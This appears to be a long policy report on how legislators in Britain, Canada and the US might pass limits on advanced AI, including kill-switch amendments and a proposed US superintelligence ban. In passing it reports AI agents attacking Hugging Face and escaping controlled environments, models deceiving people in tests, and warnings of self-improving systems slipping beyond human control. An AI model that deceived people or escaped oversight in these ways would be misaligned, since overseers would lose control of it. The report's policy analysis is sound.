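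### Canada guarantees a vote

Canada's House of Commons descends from the British one but rations its time differently.

| | UK House of Commons | Canadian House of Commons |
|---|---|---|
| The draw | 20 names each session | One list ranking all eligible members for the whole Parliament; about 30 at a time have a place in the queue for debate |
| Time | Five hours on each of 13 Fridays | One hour each sitting day |
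| Vote on principle | Only if the debate ends in time, or 100 members vote to end it | After two hours of debate, on separate days |
| Public spending | Minister must move a money resolution before the committee considers the spending | Minister must obtain a royal recommendation before the final vote |
| End of session | Bill lapses | Bill continues, but lapses at an election |

A Canadian member whose bill comes up for debate can count on a vote, so opponents gain nothing by making long speeches. A committee can't block the bill by failing to act, because after 60 sitting days, with one possible extension, the House treats the bill as reported. The order in which members get their turns is drawn at random. Each member gets roughly one turn in a Parliament, and those near the bottom of the list may get none.

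The **royal recommendation** is the Canadian government's strongest formal control over private members' bills. Under the constitution, the Commons may not pass a bill that spends public money unless the governor general has recommended the spending, which in practice requires ministers' agreement. A backbencher can get a spending bill through committee without the recommendation, but the Speaker will not put it to a final vote.

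A bill that only prohibits something can avoid this problem. Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to require a genetic test as a condition of a contract. The Act needed no new agency because the police and courts could enforce it. Senator James Cowan introduced it as a private member's bill. The cabinet opposed it, but most Liberal backbenchers voted for it, and the Commons passed it by 222 to 60. The Supreme Court narrowly upheld it in 2020.

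A Canadian ban on superintelligence could take the same form and reach a final vote without any minister's consent. But it would be much harder to enforce, because someone who has to take a genetic test knows about it and can complain, whereas people outside the company may not know about a dangerous training run. Adding inspectors would solve that problem, but the bill would then need a royal recommendation.

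Cowan's success was also unusual for a Senate bill. After the Senate passes a bill, an MP has to sponsor it in the Commons, where it joins the queue with other bills. The Senate passed Bill S-212, another senator's bill, but the Commons dropped it in November 2026.

### Should it be easier?

One reason to keep these limits is that an elected government has a claim to most of the timetable. Another is that ministers must raise the money that other people's bills would spend, so it is fair to let them refuse. The shout of "Object" is also defensible, because it only stops a bill from passing its second reading without debate. A law that could send researchers to prison for life should not go through on a Friday afternoon just because nobody was paying attention.

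ControlAI's draft supports the argument for scrutiny. Section 20 sets the fine for developers who fail to take the required precautions, but it refers to the wrong part of section 13, a passage on how often the Home Secretary must review the rules. Read literally, the draft would attach the fine to no offence. A committee would correct this in minutes, and ControlAI may have done so since May. The committee would need longer for the definition of automated research, because it would have to decide how much human approval is enough.

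However, British procedure often keeps a bill from getting that scrutiny. Members who talk a bill out use up hours they could have spent improving it, and a sponsor learns nothing from an anonymous objection about what to change. In 2013 the Commons Procedure Committee proposed that a bill should come to a vote by default after a full day's debate. Canada's rules go further and take an hour a day from government business.

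A guaranteed vote might not help Sobel. At current levels of support, the Commons would probably reject his ban, and ministers could then cite the defeat whenever anyone raised the subject. Without a guaranteed vote, he avoids that defeat, and MPs who signed ControlAI's statement avoid having to show whether they would vote for a ban.

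## Amending government bills and pressing ministers at Westminster

Backbenchers who want limits on AI try to add them to government bills because, unlike Alex Sobel's own bill, these have debating time and enough votes to pass. Their main target has been the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which extends to data centres the security rules that cover services such as energy and water. According to UK Parliament, ministers introduced it in November 2025, carried it over into the session that began in May 2026, and sent it to the House of Lords on 17 June.

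### How an amendment succeeds or fails

An amendment has to fall within the bill's **scope**, the subject the bill deals with. A cyber security bill can plausibly include a power over data centres, but not a general ban on superintelligence. Members sometimes test this limit. According to UK Parliament's August list of amendments, Baroness Kidron, a peer who belongs to no party, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to one of the bill's definitions to find out whether it covered chatbots. An amendment like this makes a minister explain the bill even if the wording never changes.

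In the Commons, the Speaker decides which amendments members may debate at report stage and groups related ones. Being included in a group does not guarantee an amendment a vote. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records the chair of a committee sitting in February reminding members that they had to ask if they wanted a vote on an amendment further down a group. At report stage the Speaker can refuse such a request, and the timetable leaves room for only a few votes.

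An amendment that reaches a vote usually faces a whipped majority. On 24 November 2026 the Conservatives supported a change to one of the Lords amendments to the cyber bill. The change lost by 278 votes to 93, and none of the 275 Labour MPs who voted supported it, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026). Members propose many hundreds of amendments to a major bill and only a handful succeed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Schedule 1* (2026).

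No party has a majority in the Lords, so peers defeat the government much more often than MPs do. Their amendments go to the Commons, which can accept them, reject them or offer something else "in lieu". If peers insist, the bill passes back and forth until one House gives way. Peers usually yield because they are unelected, but a government short of time may concede something first.

A dispute over children's use of social media shows the kind of concession to expect, a power that ministers are free never to use. Early in 2026 peers added a ban for under-16s to a government bill on schools. In March MPs rejected it by 307 votes to 173 and instead gave the technology secretary a power to restrict or ban children's access, according to The National's *British MPs reject ban on social media for under-16s* (2026). John McDonnell was the only Labour rebel. Another 107 Labour MPs abstained, though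 some may have been away. Peers then proposed a version under which ministers "must", rather than "may", raise the age limit within 12 months. MPs rejected that too, by 260 to 161, according to de Wolfe's *MPs reject social media ban for under-16s for third time*.

Ministers have a serious argument for preferring powers to change the law over specific bans. In March, peers voted 203 to 148 to make it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, objected that the offence required no intent and would not reach companies overseas. He wanted a broad power to change online safety law because there was "no stable technological line" between kinds of chatbot. Kidron, who had proposed the offence, replied that the government's version "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection", according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply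 AI chatbots*.

### The "kill switch" amendment

Sobel worked with ControlAI on an amendment that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. *Alex Sobel's amendment* (UK Parliament, 2026) lists 11 co-sponsors: seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and the independent Iqbal Mohamed. One of the Conservatives, George Freeman, is a former science minister.

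The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- that something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network;
- that an AI system in use had caused or contributed to the compromise;
- that it was reasonably likely to lead to large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

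The minister could then order the shutdown of a whole data centre or of one AI system running in it, and would have to give Parliament reasons within seven days. Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment and rehearse shutdowns, and failing to do so would be an offence. An operator could challenge enforcement action in the High Court, which could award compensation.

The amendment was weaker than its nickname suggests. Under it, ministers "may" create these powers by regulations, so a government that disliked the idea could have chosen not to. It also defined an AI system "used or deployed" as one available to many people in Britain or to essential services, which seems to exclude a model still in training. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's head, nonetheless said the amendment would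 help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence in Britain. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the text as potentially the first legal definition of superintelligence, but the word appears only in a list of subjects for a six-monthly government report and would place no duty on developers there.

MPs debated the amendment on 16 June in one group with 18 other new clauses and 28 smaller amendments, but never voted on it, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). MPs held three votes on amendments that day, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Two concerned a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology and a register of hostile states. In the third, MPs rejected by 246 to 162 an amendment Sobel had co-sponsored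 to stop officials sharing data with countries that do not hold fair trials, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026). Either Sobel did not press for a vote on the kill switch amendment or the chair did not allow one, but MPs would probably have rejected it too.

### The Lords version and the government's own clause

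By September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones had proposed a kill switch in the Lords. The government resisted it on the grounds that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The objection has some force, because many of the models that British organisations use run on computers abroad, which a British minister cannot switch off, and closing a data centre in Britain could also cut off a hospital or bank that shares it. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, also reported a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology. But the government's objection does not deal with an attack run from a British data centre, where a shutdown would be most useful.

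Peers also proposed changes to the institutions that oversee AI. Lord Tarassenko sought legal powers for the AI Security Institute. Lord Birt wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend extending the rules to new sectors. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government rejected the single regulator and proposed 64 amendments of its own.

On 19 October ministers proposed their own clause about AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and to prevent more of them, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith's (2026) critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a "critical supplier" wherever it was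 based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and impose sanctions if it refused.

Both descriptions can be true, since a clause with a modest purpose can still confer wide powers. How far these powers reach will depend mainly on the regulations. Smith's complaint about scrutiny is harder to answer, because ministers added the clause at the last stage when peers could make substantial changes, leaving perhaps one day to examine it. On either account, the government has asked for power to investigate developers, but not to stop them training a model.

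Ministers had again refused a specific measure and offered a general power. This does not prove that the campaign for a kill switch produced the clause, because the summer's attacks already gave ministers enough reason to want such a power.

Peers do not appear to have added a kill switch to the bill. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), published four days after MPs considered the Lords amendments, describes duties to report serious incidents within 24 hours and to warn affected customers, but no shutdown power. The Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. At that stage, peers can normally discuss only the points on which the two Houses still disagree, so a new attempt at a kill switch would probably need another bill.

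### Labour's promised AI bill

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding AI rules. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out the government's programme, the government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" and named no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a law making the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding would come within the next year.

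The reasons for delay then changed several times. In February 2025 newspapers reported that ministers were holding the bill back to stay close to the new Trump administration and avoid discouraging AI companies from investing in Britain. By June 2025 ministers wanted a larger bill that would also settle the dispute over AI and copyright, and they postponed it until after the next King's Speech. The session that opened in May 2026 still included no bill on frontier AI, the most advanced models.

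Ministers have given other reasons in 2026. They prefer to leave AI to each sector's existing regulators, which is why they rejected Birt's proposal for a single regulator. In September a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that no country could tackle the risks alone and that policy should rest on evidence from testing, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. By then the technology department no longer existed, and responsibility for the cyber bill had moved to the culture department.

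It is reasonable for Britain to want to stay close to Washington, since it has no major general-purpose AI developer of its own. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. A frontier law might increase Britain's figure, but Britain reached 7% without one, so such laws can't be the only cause of delay. The wish for a larger bill is less convincing. Copyright affects many more companies and publishers than the manifesto promise did, so combining the two gave a short bill on the most powerful models many more possible opponents.

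Each reason also implies a different condition for going ahead. Copyright could be settled in a year or two, but a government that waits for other countries to agree or for conclusive evidence could wait indefinitely.

### What select committees can compel

Select committees, which examine policy and government departments, can call witnesses and demand documents, but they have little power over anyone who refuses. Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018 and suffered no penalty. When Dominic Cummings, the former director of the Vote Leave campaign, also refused, the House found him in contempt and admonished him. Most leading AI companies are based abroad, where a British summons has no force, though they may cooperate to protect their reputations.

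Ministers attend committee hearings by convention, and the government is expected to reply to a committee's report within about two months. The government can reject every recommendation, and the committee cannot make MPs vote on its proposals.

Two committees have asked for an AI law. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers and chaired by Sobel, reported on 14 September 2026. According to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*, it found that existing laws focus on AI's users rather than its designers, and that regulators cannot test systems before release. The committee wants duties graded by risk, a single regulator and a ban on uses incompatible with human rights. Banning some uses, such as a form of surveillance, would not necessarily limit how powerful a model could become.

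In November the Commons business, innovation, science and trade committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which deals more directly with the development of powerful models. The committee's hearings produced useful evidence without compulsion. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that their safety thresholds differ and that each developer decides for itself whether it has met them. Former employees described contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from speaking out.

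The report identifies ten gaps in the law, including the lack of compulsory incident reporting and of any power to halt unsafe development. According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), the committee proposes that ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, the AI Security Institute supply evidence, and a separate regulator enforce the limits. The regulator could pause training, prohibit releases, require independent checks and suspend a service. The committee chose a title about growth and argues that safeguards would give smaller firms the confidence to adopt AI. That may make its bill easier for ministers to accept than Sobel's, though a power to pause training could be just as restrictive in use.

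Ben Lake's Commons debate on 19 November put pressure on ministers in another way. In a debate of this kind, a minister has to answer on the record, which gives campaigners something to quote later, but does not have to promise anything.

### The prime minister's evidence on 30 November

The Liaison Committee, made up mainly of select committee chairs, questions the prime minister a few times a year. Andy Burnham first appeared before it at the end of a difficult weekend. On Friday 27 November somebody attacked the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. On Sunday the AI Security Institute wrote to warn Burnham that AI's capabilities might outpace people's ability to control it, according to Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026).

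On 9 September Burnham told MPs that AI posed risks to national security but might also help to reduce them. On Monday he told the committee that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could begin to do significant harm, though he still described it as a possible force for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and put an international agreement at the top of Britain's G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street said the institute will publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting.

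In the published accounts of the session, he did not promise a domestic AI bill. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with testing, so cooperation remains voluntary. He also said it would be too late to wait for the G20 summit in November 2027 before responding, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. The cyber bill is the only measure already in Parliament that could create binding duties before then.

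| | Human rights committee | *Guardrails for Growth* | Burnham on 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| New British law | Yes | Yes, in the next session | No promise reported |
| Independent checks | Oversight body with strong powers | Compulsory, with access to models | A principle for international agreement |
| Openness about risks | Compulsory transparency | Compulsory incident reports | A principle for international agreement |
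| Power to halt AI | Ban on some uses | Regulator could pause training or block release | None proposed |

Burnham mostly credited people inside government and the AI industry for his change of emphasis. He read from the institute's letter and described his weekend calls with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He also praised his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, for improving colleagues' understanding, and admitted he "had to be persuaded" to give AI a seat in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

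The attack helps explain his urgency. Burnham said its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI, but investigators had not established who was responsible, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from organisations looking harder for signs of AI. An attack on a benefits system is mainly a reason for better cyber security, but Burnham's central demand was that people keep control of AI.

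The institute's letter fits that demand much better. In it, the institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, that this might lead to systems improving themselves without human involvement, and that clear signs of this might appear only after it had begun. The institute found no reliable evidence that current safety methods could control much more powerful systems. But it is part of the government, and Burnham chose to have the letter published. He may have used it partly to justify a policy he had already chosen, since his officials are unlikely to have devised a G20 plan in one weekend.

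Parliament's influence is easier to see in that plan. Sobel and the signatories of the September letter had already asked for AI to feature in the G20 presidency, and *Guardrails for Growth* asked for negotiating objectives within three months. But the former minister Darren Jones also called for a treaty in September, after Anthropic researchers warned about human extinction, so the idea had other advocates. Burnham's principle of independent checks may not have come from the committees either, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for independent evaluators in a November essay, according to IBTimes UK. Burnham did not announce a legal power to pause training, which was the committee's clearest demand.

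## Getting a bill through committee and onto the floor of the US Congress

Any member of the US Congress can introduce a bill, and members introduce thousands. The House numbers its bills in order, so Greg Casar's proposal to ban superintelligence, H.R. 10538, was roughly the 10,500th since January 2025. Bernie Sanders's companion bill in the Senate is S. 5493. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills on AI alone, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*.

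Very few bills become law. In 2021–22, members introduced about 15,200 bills and joint resolutions (which can also become law), and 362 became law, or 2.4%. In 2023–24, 274 of about 16,500 became law, or 1.7%. Roughly nine in ten die in committee, most without a hearing. These percentages understate how many ideas succeed, because Congress often passes a small bill by copying its text into a large one. The totals also include thousands of bills that sponsors introduced to please a group of voters and then did not pursue. A bill with determined sponsors has a better than 2% chance, unless it is as sweeping as the Sanders–Casar ban and the president opposes it.

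### What Sanders and Casar introduced

Sanders and Casar announced their proposed ban on 3 September 2026 as "forthcoming legislation" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They introduced the bill on 23 September with a narrower definition of superintelligence. Their first summary had included AI that matches human performance. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

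The pause would start at once and apply above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, above that threshold, so the pause would affect every leading developer. Once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules and the pause ended, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

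The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include deceiving humans, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying their own functions. Researchers have already found current models deceiving people in tests. This ban could affect companies well before anyone came close to superintelligence, depending on how the department interpreted those characteristics.

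Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison, according to Tom's Guide. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* defines the "corporate death penalty" as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

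### Referral and the chair's decision

Once a member introduces a bill, the chamber's presiding officer refers it to a committee on the advice of the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official. The Senate normally chooses one committee based on the bill's main subject, while the House often chooses several. Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, a record of a bill to suspend certain state AI laws, lists three House committees and "+9" more. The Sanders–Casar bill calls for export controls and would create a department, establish new crimes and assign duties to diplomats, so several House committees could claim part of it too. Any committee that receives a bill can hold it up, although the Speaker can set deadlines.

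The committee's chair then decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses give evidence, and whether to hold a **markup**, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the whole chamber. These decisions are the main form of gatekeeping, the power to keep a bill from a vote of the full House or Senate. After the midterm elections, both the Sanders and Casar bills were still in committee, according to Landes.

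Sanders's earlier data-centre bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), went to the Senate commerce committee. The committee's chair, Republican Ted Cruz, has proposed letting AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations, so he has little reason to take up the bill.

Congress needs a filter like this because neither chamber could debate 16,000 bills. Committee members also know their subject better than most of their colleagues, and a markup is the best chance to work out what a phrase like "deceive humans" would outlaw. But the party gives chairs their jobs and can remove them, so a decision that seems to be the chair's own is often the party leadership's.

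### Do bipartisan or narrower bills get further?

In September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed testing advanced AI instead of banning it. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to take part before releasing a model. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders–Casar threshold, and sets fines of at least $1 million a day. The programme would also assess how close companies were to superintelligence.

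The Senate referred this bill to Cruz's committee on the day Hawley introduced it. Although the bill had sponsors from both parties and a much milder demand, Legisletter still listed no further action in June 2026, nearly nine months later.

A supportive chair can help a bill through committee but not onto the floor. In July 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bipartisan bill to give the government's AI testing institute a basis in law. The committee's chair, Maria Cantwell, was one of the sponsors, but the full Senate never voted on the bill.

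One AI bill, Democrat Darren Soto's Consumer Safety Technology Act, has got further. The Republican-controlled House passed it in July 2025, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*. It would set up a pilot programme for a safety agency to use AI in its own work. The bill's narrow scope probably helped, but so did the absence of any restrictions on companies. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, though narrower than a ban, would still let the government delay a product worth billions.

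Other members who wanted oversight also struggled to advance bills. In September 2026, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI bills, citing AI agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov. They would have had less need to ask if the bills had a clear path through committee.

### From committee to a vote

A bill that leaves committee goes on a list, and in the House the majority party's leaders choose which listed bills reach the floor. Most major bills need a Rules Committee resolution that sets the length of debate and the amendments members may propose. Nine of the committee's 13 members come from the majority party, and the Speaker in effect picks them. The House can also pass a bill quickly under "suspension of the rules", but that takes two-thirds of those voting and is meant for bills with little opposition.

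In the Senate, the majority leader decides what to bring up, but any senator can prolong the debate, a tactic called the **filibuster**. To end it, 16 senators sign a motion for **cloture**, the Senate waits a day, and 60 of the 100 senators must vote in favour. Debate can then last another 30 hours. Supporters may need 60 votes twice, once to take up the bill and again to bring it to a final vote. Certain tax and spending bills cannot be filibustered, but their rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so they would not allow a ban on a kind of AI.

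Defenders of the 60-vote threshold say it forces the majority to find allies, so a law is less likely to disappear when power changes hands. That matters for a pause on AI because companies might wait it out if they expected the next Congress to repeal it. Opponents reply that senators representing a minority of Americans can block nearly everything. A simple majority could abolish the threshold by reinterpreting the Senate's rules, as it did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. In January 2022 Democrats tried to make an exception for a voting rights bill but lost 52 to 48 because two of their own senators opposed the exception.

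Sanders and Casar introduced companion bills partly because both chambers must pass identical text. But each chamber would amend its own version, and negotiators would have to reconcile the two. Either chamber can kill the bill at this stage by never voting on the other's changes.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If he does neither, it becomes law, unless Congress has adjourned and so prevented him from returning it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Congress has overridden only about 7% of ordinary vetoes since 1789.

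### The president's position and the White House accord

Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September that his government would "only encourage superintelligence" and would not rein it in, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he did not know the word's technical meaning. If so, he was promising to support the AI industry more than giving a considered view on building machines that surpass people. Either position is about equally bad for a bill that would pause the industry's leading work. Trump also described AI as a race that America was winning, Roll Call reports, and a domestic pause conflicts directly with that view.

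A week later Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A member of Congress who would rather not vote for a ban can now point to the accord and ask for time to see whether it works. But companies that have accepted external auditors will find it harder to argue that a law requiring outside audits is unworkable.

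People who worry about AI are also divided over the bill. According to the Los Angeles Times, some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for pushing Congress to act but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Roll Call reports that Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

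### Ways round a chair

Party leaders can bypass a committee by having the Rules Committee send a bill straight to the House floor. Any senator can place a new bill directly on the list for debate, but the majority leader still has to call it up. Senators can also try to attach their text to another bill as a rider. A majority of a House committee's members can call a meeting that the chair has refused to hold, but they almost never do, because the chair controls much of what they want for their own bills.

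House members can use a **discharge petition** to get around leaders who oppose a bill. Once a bill has spent 30 legislative days in committee, any member can start a petition to bring it out, and 218 signatures force a vote. The names are public, so leaders can see whom to pressure, and constituents can see who has refused to sign. Members filed 563 petitions between 1931 and 2002, but only 47 gathered enough signatures, and by the usual count two of the bills became law. Some of the other petitions led leaders to schedule a vote or offer a compromise before all the signatures were gathered.

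In the best-known recent success, Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted to make the Justice Department publish its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Massie filed a petition on 2 September 2025. It used a placeholder bill that had been in committee since January, so supporters did not have to wait the 30 days required for a new bill. All the Democrats and four Republicans signed. Adelita Grijalva, an Arizona Democrat, signed last, on 12 November. She had won a special election seven weeks earlier, but the Speaker had only just sworn her in.

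Trump had fought the petition, and the White House had pressed Republican signatories to withdraw. When he saw that it would succeed, he told Republicans to vote for the bill. The House passed it on 18 November by 427 votes to 1, the Senate agreed the same day without a recorded vote, and Trump signed it the next day.

Several things made this case unusual. The Republican majority was so small that four defectors were enough. The bill was short and ordered one department to publish documents. It needed no new agency and threatened no industry. Voters in both parties cared about it, and a member who voted no risked seeming to protect a sex offender. Above all, opposition collapsed once a vote became certain, which suggests that many Republicans had objected more to holding the vote than to the bill itself.

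A petition on health insurance the following month is a better guide to what a contested AI bill would face. It forced a House vote on a three-year extension of some subsidies, which passed 230 to 196 in January 2026. But the Senate had already voted 51 to 48 for a three-year extension in December, short of the 60 votes needed, so majority support in both chambers was not enough. A discharge petition can get a bill past a House committee chair, the Rules Committee and the Speaker, but it has no effect on the Senate.

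### What changes in January 2027

All pending bills lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the ban will need new bill numbers, committee referrals and cosponsor signatures. Casar and Sanders said in September that the ban should be a top priority if Democrats won both chambers, Common Dreams reports. Democrats have since won both.

| Stage | What a ban needs | What the midterms change |
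|---|---|---|
| Committee | A chair willing to hold a markup, then a majority of the committee | Democrats become chairs and hold most seats |
| House floor | Time from the leaders, then 218 votes if all members take part | Democratic leaders set the agenda, with at least 259 seats |
| Senate floor | Time from the majority leader, then 60 votes to end debate | A Democrat becomes leader; the threshold stays |
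| President | Trump's signature, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes | Nothing; his term runs to January 2029 |

A Democratic Senate majority would help AI bills most at the start, in committee. Cantwell, the commerce committee's senior Democrat, would by custom replace Cruz as chair. Her 2024 bill shows that she will schedule AI legislation, but not that she would schedule a ban.

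Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats before the election and would have needed to gain 13 to reach 60 on their own. Landes expects the Senate's procedural hurdles to remain despite the new majority, and doubts that all Democrats would support a bill with 20-year prison sentences. To override a veto in the House, Democrats would need all their own members and about 31 Republicans.

With these numbers, a weaker bill has a better chance. At least one Republican senator, Hawley, already supports a binding duty on developers in the form of compulsory testing, whereas both sponsors of the ban are on the left. Democrats may also want a vote on the ban that they expect to lose, because it would put Republicans on record before the 2028 election.

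### Whether leaders block majorities or filter out weak bills

Political scientists disagree about how often committees and party leaders stop bills that most members want. In *Setting the Agenda* (2005), Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins compare the majority party to a cartel. They argue that its members give their leaders control of the agenda, and that the leaders use it to block floor votes on bills that would split the party, even those a cross-party majority would pass. Their main evidence is that the House passes a bill over the opposition of most majority-party members on only a few per cent of final votes, and over the opposition of most minority-party members far more often.

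Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* (1998) that a bill's fate depends on particular legislators near the middle of the range of opinion: the senator whose vote would make 60, and the members whose votes would make two-thirds against a veto. On this view, most bills die because those legislators don't support them, and a chair who shelves one is stopping a bill that would have failed anyway. Krehbiel later pointed out that Cox and McCubbins's evidence also fits his account. The majority party usually includes the member at the midpoint of House opinion, so it would seldom lose a final vote even if its leaders had no power over the agenda.

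*Gatekeeping*, a 2006 article by Christophe Crombez, Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel, disputes the idea that committee chairs are gatekeepers. It notes that a House majority of 218 members can use a discharge petition to take any bill from any committee and get a vote on it.

The immigration bill of 2013 shows how hard it is to tell whether party leaders are blocking a bill that a majority would pass. The Senate passed it by 68 votes to 32. John Boehner, the Republican Speaker, refused to bring it up in the House because most of his party opposed it, though supporters believed that Democrats and a minority of Republicans had the votes to pass it. When Democrats started a discharge petition for a similar bill in 2014, fewer than 200 members signed, and the Republicans who said they favoured reform did not. Krehbiel's side concludes that the majority did not exist. Cox and McCubbins's side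 sees the missing signatures as evidence of the leaders' power, because a Republican who signed would have publicly defied the party and might have lost a committee seat or campaign money.

Both sides are partly right, and they disagree largely about what it means to want a bill. Some members would vote for a bill if it came up but will not risk anything to bring it up. Leaders can block a majority made up of such members, even a large one. In the Epstein case, 218 members signed the petition and 427 voted for the bill.

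James Curry and Frances Lee's *The Limits of Party* (2020) found that many of the majority parties' own priorities since the 1980s failed even when one party held both chambers and the presidency, often because its members disagreed among themselves. A party that controls the agenda can stop other people's bills much more reliably than it can pass its own, which is a reason for caution about 2027.

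Krehbiel's account fits the evidence on the Sanders–Casar ban better so far. Nobody has shown that the bill has 218 supporters in the House, let alone 60 in the Senate, and even sympathetic campaigners want something milder. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is a more plausible case of gatekeeping, since it had sponsors from both parties and the committee took no recorded step on it. But without a vote or a long list of cosponsors, its support is unknown. A discharge petition for either proposal in 2027 would publicly list the House members willing to act against their leaders to advance it.

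## Attaching a limit to annual US spending and defence bills

A rider is most likely to become law when it is attached to a bill that the president and most members of Congress need. Annual appropriations bills qualify, because a department without money has to stop most of its work. So does the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and has become law every year since 1961. A senator who dislikes a rider may still vote for the bill, because voting against the bill would also mean voting against the armed forces.

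The president faces the same choice, since the Constitution lets him sign or veto a bill only as a whole. In 1996 Congress passed a law that let presidents cancel individual spending items, but the Supreme Court struck it down two years later. Agencies also cannot spend money without an appropriation from Congress, so legislators can end a government programme by refusing to fund it, without needing inspectors or prosecutors.

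Riders have a poor reputation because they can skip the hearings and committee work that a separate bill would get. Their defenders reply that control of money is the strongest power Congress has over an unwilling president, and that both chambers still vote on the final text.

### How riders fail

Germaneness rules, which require amendments to be relevant to a bill's subject, keep many riders out. The House has such a rule and also bars new legislation in annual spending bills, though members may forbid the use of funds for a stated purpose. The Senate is looser but also restricts what members can add to spending bills. House leaders can have the Rules Committee waive the House's rules, so a rider they support seldom fails because of them.

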